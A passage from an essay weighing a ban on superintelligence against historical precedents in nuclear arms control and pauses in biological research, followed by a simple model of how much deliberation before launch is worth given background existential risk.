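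Six members of the General Advisory Committee wanted the United States never to build the hydrogen bomb, because they thought a weapon with no limit to its power would be useful mainly for killing civilians. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to renounce it only if other countries pledged to do the same. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test from far away.

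Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared what would happen if only the Soviet Union had it. Acheson, by then secretary of state, doubted that anyone could persuade a hostile and suspicious government to disarm by setting an example. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for about seven minutes. He reportedly asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he decided to go ahead. He announced the decision that day.

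The debate had taken three months, nearly all of it in secret, and concerned a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. Calculations during 1950 showed that the design Teller had in mind would probably fail, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable one until early 1951. The estimates of cost and time depended on the design, but the committee's moral arguments did not.

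Officials had another chance to wait in 1952. A panel that Acheson had appointed, again under Oppenheimer and with Bush as a member, urged the government to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and propose a ban on such tests. The ban would not need inspectors on Soviet soil, which had been the obstacle in 1946, because no government would rely on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested and an explosion that large would be impossible to hide. The panel also thought it wrong to commit the next president days before an election. Truman let the test go ahead on 1 November, three days before the vote. The explosion released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

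Later writers have argued over whether this was a lost opportunity. McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary and later Kennedy's national security adviser, thought it was a real chance that the government barely considered. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in 1976 that waiting would have been fairly safe, because the United States had a large stock of atomic bombs and, even if the Soviet Union had tested first, could have caught up before the Soviet lead mattered. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, but did not test a hydrogen bomb comparable to the American one until November 1955, three years after the American test.

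Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, provided the main evidence on the other side. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and pressed on. His group had been working on the weapon since 1948, before Truman made any decision. This is good evidence against unilateral restraint in 1950, but weaker evidence against a test ban in 1952, partly because a ban would have been easy to check and partly because Stalin died in March 1953. A delay of a few months would have let new leaders on both sides consider a ban. Nobody could have known in advance that Stalin would die then, but the example is a reason to value time even when current leaders seem unlikely to change their minds.

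### From Cuba to the treaties of 1963 and 1968

Talks on a test ban began in 1958, after radioactive fallout from tests alarmed the public in many countries. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The following month it set off the largest bomb ever tested. The talks were stuck on how much inspection to allow, the same question that had divided Baruch and Gromyko. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three.

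The Cuban missile crisis made the American and Soviet governments more willing to reach agreements. Messages between Moscow and Washington had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". In July, American, Soviet and British negotiators drafted the Partial Test Ban Treaty in about ten days. They finished so quickly because they dropped the ban on underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The treaty banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

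Fear probably sped up the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but it could not have been signed so soon if diplomats had not prepared most of the text over the previous five years. Concern about fallout, the Soviet quarrel with China and the knowledge both sides had gained from earlier tests also helped. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out about two thirds of its nuclear tests after 1963, and France and China, which did not sign, tested in the atmosphere afterwards.

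The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, recognised five nuclear states and required other members not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming, but set no date. This is close to the order Baruch had wanted. The countries without bombs opened their plants to inspectors first, and the countries with bombs were to give them up later, which they still have not done more than half a century on.

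The treaty has done better at limiting the number of nuclear states. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. American alliances and the cost of the weapons also helped, so it is hard to say how many countries the treaty itself stopped.

### Building first and limiting later

Diplomats kept negotiating throughout the arms race, but countries built weapons much faster than they agreed on limits. Seventeen years passed between Baruch's speech and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and another five before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that time the world's arsenal grew from a handful of bombs to roughly 40,000. Deliberation helped governments communicate in a crisis and agree on limits that they could check from outside each other's territory or that fell mainly on other countries, but it did not keep any government from building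 a weapon that a rival might also build.

Governments could build thousands of nuclear weapons and limit them later, but that order may not work for superintelligence. If the danger comes mostly from building it, a treaty signed afterwards would be too late. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear tests and missiles. Both points favour banning superintelligence before anyone builds it. Negotiators failed to agree on an early ban on nuclear weapons in 1946, even though everyone had already seen what the bomb could do.

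The record may also make the danger look smaller than it was. At the height of the Cuban crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo before other officers calmed him down. Firing it might have started a nuclear war nine months before the test ban.

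Suppose that someone in 1945 thought the risk of nuclear war over the next 23 years was equally likely to be 5 percent or 50 percent. The absence of war would raise their confidence in the 5 percent estimate only to about 66 percent. Most historians of these negotiations work in countries that a war would have destroyed, so they could write their histories only because there was no war.

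## What do pauses in biological research show?

In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop some of their own experiments before these had harmed anyone. They had learned to join DNA from different species and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. This halt and later pauses in biology are closer precedents than nuclear arms control for stopping dangerous research while people decide what to do, because the nuclear powers kept building weapons while they argued about control.

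### From a telephone call to a halt

The worry began three years before the halt. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, about an experiment that Berg's student Janet Mertz had described at a summer course. She planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment early in 1972. Many people in the new field had trained as biochemists and did not know how microbiologists avoid infecting themselves (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

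The question became urgent in 1973, when Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues showed a fairly easy way to copy foreign genes in bacteria. That summer, scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work. His group met for a day in April 1974 and published its letter on 26 July.

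In that letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The halt was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks with few data. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

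Everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A company that sold the enzymes for cutting DNA helped by enclosing a notice telling customers not to use them for the experiments in the letter. Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the same experiments, a year after smallpox from a London laboratory had killed two people.

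### What the conference decided

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. The journalists had to stay to the end before filing their stories.

Some scientists thought there was no danger. Others feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the halt permanent, or that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate changed direction when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

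The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concluded that most work could resume under one of four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks and showers. The precautions would be strictest at first and change with the evidence, much like the adaptive limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose for AI. Scientists would still put off work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and batches of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

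David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of people from discussion. The conference also did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him.

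### Guidelines and the argument in Cambridge

Turning the conference's principles into rules took more than twice as long as calling the conference.

| Step | Date | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference | February 1975 | 7 months |
| National Academy of Sciences approves the conference report | May 1975 | 10 months |
| NIH issues its first guidelines | June 1976 | 23 months |
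| Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopts its own rules | February 1977 | 2½ years |
| Workshops review the hazards | 1977–1978 | 3 to 4 years |
| NIH's first major loosening of the guidelines takes effect | January 1979 | 4½ years |

In the summer of 1975, an NIH committee produced draft guidelines that many scientists thought weaker than the Asilomar recommendations. Berg criticised the draft, 48 biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened it in December. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, then insisted on public hearings, which some of the scientists disliked. The final guidelines combined four levels of physical containment with three levels of weakened bacteria. At the middle level of weakening, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Peterson dates the return to experiments to these guidelines, so the halt, which was meant to last until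 the conference, lasted nearly two years for many laboratories.

The NIH could only withhold money, since it had no legal power to regulate anyone. This worked because it funded most of the research. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the field, but none passed.

Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory caused a public dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the request. It appointed a review board, which according to Peterson had seven citizens from different parts of the city, a doctor and the city's health commissioner. The board questioned scientists on both sides and reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead with precautions beyond the federal ones. The council agreed the next month and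 added monitoring of the workers' health.

The Cambridge review is encouraging for people who want the public to decide about superintelligence. A board of mostly people with no training in the subject heard from experts who disagreed and reached a workable decision in about five months. But the board had a narrow question, existing guidelines to build on, and authority over only one city.

Meanwhile, the evidence grew more reassuring. The workshops of 1977 and 1978 generally concluded that the feared "super pathogens" would not appear, and the weakened bacteria gave further protection. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that biologists had by then done hundreds of millions of these experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The public argument took longer to settle than the scientists' own. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes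 about five years of hearings, lawsuits and recriminations after the conference.

### Was the agenda too narrow?

Historians and other scholars have criticised Asilomar as a debate among experts who stood to gain from continuing the research. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that the participants limited the question to the risks they knew best and then expected the public to defer to them. The three trace the long fight over genetically modified crops to subjects the conference left out, such as ecology, patents and the effect on farmers. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and doing it in private. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut sees Asilomar's main legacy as its model of scientists governing themselves, more than its rules.

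The historian Susan Wright goes further. In an email that Biosafety Now's *spineless again* quotes, she calls the conference a political event, meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. On her account, the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. (Biosafety Now is an advocacy group, and Wright is a member.)

Berg defends the narrow agenda on the grounds that the meeting lasted only a few days, most of the other uses were still far off, and the pressing question was whether the planned experiments would make anyone ill. He also thinks the scientists gained the public's trust by raising the danger themselves.

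A second conference at Asilomar in February 2025 gives some support to his view. About 300 people from six continents discussed subjects from biological weapons to Indigenous knowledge. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that they could not agree on a position even for each theme, and published 27 statements, each backed by at least a tenth of those present. Cobb regards these statements as starting points. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers had chosen a broad programme and the participants had no single decision to make.

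Asilomar's exclusion of weapons is harder to defend. The Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with them, but according to Cobb the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Scientists can agree among themselves about laboratory accidents, but such an agreement does not restrain a government that wants a weapon. A small group of experts could settle the technical safety of superintelligence, as at Asilomar, but governments would have to be involved in deciding who may build it.

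### Pauses in influenza research

Later pauses concerned research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. By 2011, two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such work, to give governments and the public time to discuss it. They ended the halt a year later, in January 2013, saying it had served its purpose, although those with American funding had to wait for new review rules before resuming.

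Accidents at American government laboratories in 2014 reopened the question of whether to pause dangerous research on viruses. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for research expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more dangerous. The government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits. The pause lasted three years and two months, until a new process for reviewing proposals was ready in December 2017.

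During those years, expert estimates of the danger differed by a factor of millions. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch study, replied that such an accident in his laboratory would happen less than once in 33 billion years. No experiment could safely settle which estimate was closer to the truth.

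The debate resumed after Covid-19. In May 2025 President Trump ended federal funding for dangerous work of this kind in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. They missed his 120-day deadline.

### Mirror life

The most recent debate is about "mirror life", which nobody has made. Many of life's molecules, including proteins and DNA, come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away and said nobody should try to create them unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe.

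One of the 38 was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had worked towards mirror cells herself. In a report by Connecticut Public (2025), she contrasts the 1975 fears about combining the properties of existing organisms with the prospect of engineering something that does not exist in nature. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting discussed whether to ban or regulate such research, and who should decide. As of 2026, nobody had announced making a mirror organism and no treaty dealt specifically with the subject, so restraint still depended mainly on researchers and their funders.

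Of all these cases, the proposed restrictions on mirror life are the most like a ban on superintelligence. The danger would come from a future creation that might be impossible to recall, and most of the restrictions the scientists proposed would apply only to the organism itself. Chemists could go on making mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs, much as companies could go on making tool AI under a ban on superintelligence. Cobb thinks people should debate a technology before it is commercialized. That is still possible for mirror life, but general AI systems, from which superintelligence would probably develop, are already a large business.

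### How far the comparison holds

The recombinant DNA halt removed the hazard it was meant to address, because the hazard came from the experiments. It delayed useful research but did not prolong a danger that the research would have ended. A tool-only period might prolong dangers that superintelligence would have ended. The biologists' halt was also short. At Ord's estimated rate for dangers other than AI, a two-year wait would carry only about a 0.15 percent existential risk, but some proposals would extend the wait to decades.

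The influenza pauses come closer to a tool-only period. Natural viruses kept evolving during them, and supporters of the research said it would help people prepare for a pandemic. If they were right, each pause delayed a defence while the danger continued. The NIH exempted some projects from the funding pause partly for this reason.

The biologists also had fewer people to persuade. About 130 scientists at Asilomar could speak for much of their field, and 39 signatories were enough to stop the influenza work. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the AI research their proposal would ban.

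Commercial interests were small in 1974, but they existed. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, four months into the halt. The named inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed the letter asking others to stop. Berg learned of the application weeks before the conference and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Cobb thinks such publicity would have made the scientists' self-regulation look like a way of getting rich.

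Boyer helped found Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. By early 1977 laboratories were racing to copy the gene for insulin, and a researcher at Boyer's university used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the scientists kept working with the results for about a month after discovering the breach, and eventually destroyed them. Commercial pressure was therefore weakening the rules within three years of the letter. AI companies have so far delayed their own work by weeks, and they already compete for far more money.

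The recombinant DNA dispute also ended quickly because biologists could test much of the danger safely, using weakened bacteria, and the danger turned out to be small. The halt is good evidence that scientists can stop work and restart it under rules. It is weak evidence about whether a pause can prevent a catastrophe, since there was probably none to prevent, and about how long people would hold back if the evidence stayed ambiguous. The influenza dispute, still unresolved 13 years after the first pause, is a better guide to the second question.

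## How much must deliberation improve the outcome to justify its risk?

People could build a safe superintelligence and still use it badly. They might let one government use it to rule the rest of the world, or hurriedly adopt laws that nobody could later change. Binder's model leaves out this danger, and so also leaves out the better choices that the long reflection was meant to produce.

### Adding the value of a better choice

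Let *v* be the expected value of the future after a safe launch, as a share of the best future people could attain. If deliberation leads people to use superintelligence more wisely, *v* rises while they wait. The quantity to maximise is then

*V*(*T*) = *S*(*T*) × *p*(*T*) × *v*(*T*)

and the best date is the one at which

*p*′/*p* + *v*′/*v* = *h*

This is a new extension of Binder's model, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. (Thorstad has studied a related race. According to the *Summary* of one of his papers, the value of preventing extinction depends on how fast the world improves compared with how fast the risk accumulates.)

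Suppose that researchers have finished their safety work, so *p* no longer changes, and that 50 years of deliberation would raise *v* from 40 percent to 60 percent. That is growth of 0.8 percent a year, enough to justify a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year but not one of 1 percent. Waiting would raise the expected value from 40 percent of the best attainable future to 57 percent under the lower hazard. Under the higher hazard it would reduce the expected value to 36 percent, because humanity would have only a 61 percent chance of surviving the wait.

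The table shows how high *v* must be after 50 years for the wait to break even, if it starts at 40 percent.

| Yearly hazard | Value that deliberation must reach |
|---|---|
| 0.001% (tournament superforecasters) | 40.0% |
| 0.02% (tournament specialists) | 40.4% |
| 0.077% (Ord, without AI) | 41.6% |
| 0.1% | 42.1% |
| 0.1%, with a ban that fails at 1% a year | 54.0% |
| 1% | 65.9% |

The fragile-ban row assumes that a hurried launch is half as likely to succeed as a planned one, and that *v* rises at a steady rate. So on most estimates of existential risk, fairly small improvements in the outcome would justify 50 years of deliberation, unless the ban is unreliable.

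If deliberation lasted much longer, the danger would outweigh any possible improvement. Since *v* cannot exceed 100 percent, deliberation that starts at 40 percent can multiply it by at most 2.5. At Ord's rate for dangers other than AI, even a perfect result could not justify waiting more than about 1,200 years. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the limit would be 92 years. Achieving security first, as Ord proposed, is therefore necessary for a reflection lasting thousands of years but not for one lasting a few decades.

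If safety research is still making progress, deliberation can justify a longer wait even when it would not justify waiting by itself. In Binder's example with a hazard of 1 percent, a rise in *v* of 0.8 percent a year lengthens the best wait from 17 years to 33. But the expected value at year 33 is only about two percentage points higher than at year 17, so this is a weak reason to wait the extra 16 years.

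### How much room is there for improvement?

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks the future has a great deal of room for improvement. He estimates that humanity has about an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the future will be worth only about 10 percent of the best feasible one. On those figures, raising the 10 percent to 12.5 percent would be worth as much as removing all risk to humanity's survival this century. If 50 years of deliberation could achieve that, it would justify accepting a risk of up to about 0.45 percent a year, roughly six times Ord's estimate of the annual risk from sources other than AI.

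A low starting value leaves plenty of room for improvement, but deliberation might not raise it. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that people may be unable to improve the long-run future except by preventing a catastrophe. He also repeats Trammell's point that a world that needed saving from extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated. A catastrophe in such a world would destroy less value than average, but deliberation would probably achieve less there too.

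Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people acting for the good of the world should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. It implies that they should launch as soon as further waiting no longer makes survival more likely, however much their choices are still improving. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue against the rule. They divide the effect of any action into a change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe and a change in how good the future is if humanity avoids one. In the 50-year example with a hazard of 0.1 percent, deliberation loses about 2 points through the added risk and gains 19 through better choices. With a hazard of 1 percent, it loses 16 and gains 12.

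The two philosophers think Maxipok would be right if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost ideal. They examine three reasons for believing this:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might gradually find its way to the best kind of society. They reply that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.
- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, so that a happy and peaceful society of a hundred billion people would already be close to it. They reply that there seems to be no such limit to how bad a future can be.
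- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than all the likely alternatives, so that any society that missed it would achieve almost nothing. They are undecided about this.

They add that different groups may divide up the resources of space, and some may use their share much better than others. The total value could then lie anywhere between the extremes.

These replies make it hard to believe that *v* is already near its maximum. But some of the obstacles they describe would remain even with better arguments. Decades of moral debate would not help if a dictator took control and ignored the result, so to raise *v*, deliberation would have to settle who controls superintelligence as well as what it should do.

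Waiting could also lower *v*. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that eliminates a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the whole future 5 percent less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. Under maxipok, this government is the better choice even though it does more harm than good. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence could involve a similar trade-off. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, permanently losing 5 percent of the future's value is as bad as about 51 years of exposure to catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a pause might create such an apparatus of control, or cause a recession in which people come to see the world as a fight over limited resources.

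### Could people reflect after the launch instead?

Only improvements that people could not make after the launch should count towards *v*′. If an aligned superintelligence left every important choice open, people could deliberate under its protection, and most of the reason to deliberate before the launch would disappear.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that reflection has to be a separate phase. In *Beyond Maxipok*, he proposes aiming for "good reflective governance", in which the people or systems that steer the future keep making good decisions and improving how they make them. He thinks a world that achieved this would tend to stay that way, because those in charge would want their successors to decide at least as well. Decision-makers could keep considering new questions into the distant future.

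Unlike MacAskill and Assadi, Cotton-Barratt thinks that the great futures are all about equally good and far better than nearly everything else. In the extended model, *v* would then be mainly the chance that a sound way of making decisions ends up in control. People would have to avoid handing control to something that could never discover what is ultimately valuable, but they would not have to discover it themselves before the launch.

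He also thinks it is too early to commit to any particular version of good reflective governance. Nobody knows all the ingredients, and he worries more about leaving something out than about including too much, since people reflecting well could discard what they did not need. For roughly the next twenty years, he would rather strengthen habits that make success more likely, such as truth-seeking and cooperation. In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, he therefore gives higher priority to AI that helps people reflect and cooperate. Tool AI could do much of this work.

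There are stronger arguments for reflecting after powerful AI arrives. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI might eventually make more progress on moral questions in a few years than people could make in a thousand. If so, fifty years of unaided deliberation would gain little that people could not soon learn with AI's help. One reader of the essay doubts that current AI systems reason creatively enough for this, but he also opposes a long delay. He thinks every step of reasoning can introduce a mistake, so people who think for a long time without testing their ideas are likely to go badly wrong. He would combine reflection with expansion into space.

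His point about testing is good, and it also applies to a tool-only period. While the ban lasted, people could try out AI tools for debate and new institutions, but they could not safely try out a permanent arrangement for controlling superintelligence.

A launch might not leave the choice open, mainly because, as MacAskill and Assadi argue, advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It could copy itself exactly, keep backups and check that its goals had not changed. A dictator who secured power for only ten years might use that time to gain another twenty, and acquire such an AI before those ended. MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to see values or power permanently settled as it is to see human extinction. On that view, preventing anyone from using superintelligence to decide the remaining questions for good is the work that must be done before the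 launch.

### What keeping the choice open is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose that one government might control superintelligence or many governments might share it. One arrangement would lead to a future worth 80 percent of the best attainable, and the other to a future worth 20 percent, but nobody knows which is which. People who launched now and could not change the arrangement would expect a future worth 50 percent. The table shows how much risk they should accept to deliberate first.

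| What people can learn and undo | Value if they launch now | Value if they deliberate first | Highest cumulative risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation always finds the better arrangement, and the choice is final | 50% | 80% | 37.5% |
| Deliberation finds it seven times in ten, and the choice is final | 50% | 62% | 19% |
| Deliberation always finds it, but people could also correct half of all bad launches | 65% | 80% | 19% |
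| People could correct every bad launch | 80% | 80% | 0% |

A cumulative risk of 19 percent over 50 years is about 0.4 percent a year. People should accept more risk from deliberating when the launch is harder to undo and when they expect to learn more. Information has option value only if it could change the decision, so deliberation would be worth nothing to a government whose decision was already final.

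Waiting is worth less if someone else may make the choice first. Suppose a rival has a 30 percent chance of launching first and would impose the worse arrangement. If deliberation finds the better one 70 percent of the time, waiting gives a 49 percent chance of getting it, slightly less than launching now. This doesn't count any danger from war or disease.

### Between an open-ended wait and none

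People could lose less by waiting if they settled the most urgent questions first. Suppose that deliberation can again raise *v* from 40 percent towards 60, but that every ten years it achieves half of the remaining improvement. After 50 years *v* would be about 59 percent, nearly the same as before. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, people should deliberate for 14 years, which would raise the expected value from 40 to 46 percent. A steady gain of 0.8 percent a year would not justify any wait at the same hazard. If the hazard were 0.1 percent a year, they should deliberate for a little over 45 years.

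This design assumes that people can tell which questions a launch would settle for good, and can leave the others open. Treaties could help keep them open. For example, MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, so that nobody could settle who gets them merely by arriving first.

Governments could also set dates for reviewing the ban. MacAskill and Assadi favour reauthorization clauses, which would require governments to explicitly renew major treaties. These clauses protect later generations from being bound by a mistake, but they work only if governments can still agree when the date comes. If a ban needed renewal every five years and had a 10 percent chance of failing each time, it would have only a 39 percent chance of lasting 50 years. With renewal every ten years, the chance would be 66 percent.

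A ban could instead continue unless governments voted to end it. Bostrom fears that a pause intended to be short might become permanent in this way. But in Binder's first example, launching 20 years too early loses more than launching 20 years too late. While the hazard is as low as in that example and safety work is still making progress, it would be safer for the ban to continue by default.

Governments could also agree on conditions that would shorten or extend the wait if the background hazard changed. Suppose the risk of building starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, *v* rises from 40 to 60 percent over 50 years, and the hazard is 0.1 percent. People should then wait the full 50 years. If the hazard rose permanently to 1 percent in year 20, they should launch in year 33. If it rose to 5 percent in year 20 but returned to normal a year later, they should still wait the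 full 50 years, because waiting would have an expected value of 55 percent, compared with 44 percent for an immediate launch. So a severe crisis is a poor reason to launch if it will probably pass.

Such conditions assume that people can detect a change in the hazard, but estimates of its present level differ more than seventyfold. Governments would have to rely on visible events, such as the collapse of a treaty or the use of a nuclear weapon, and a government that wanted superintelligence could exaggerate the danger. Governments would also decide whether to launch during a crisis, when people tend to compare options less carefully. It would be safer for these events to trigger a review than to end the ban automatically.

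Evidence about safety could also guide how long to wait. In Bostrom's model, a system is tested again each time safety work cuts its risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe has a 30 percent chance of failing a test. The results usually separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

Nobody has a comparable test of whether deliberation has raised *v*. Reviewers could check some of the conditions MacAskill lists in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, such as whether a wide variety of futures is still possible and whether better arguments win out over time. But a society could meet these conditions and still choose badly, so reviewers would have to decide whether further deliberation was worth its risk without directly measuring what earlier deliberation had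 achieved.
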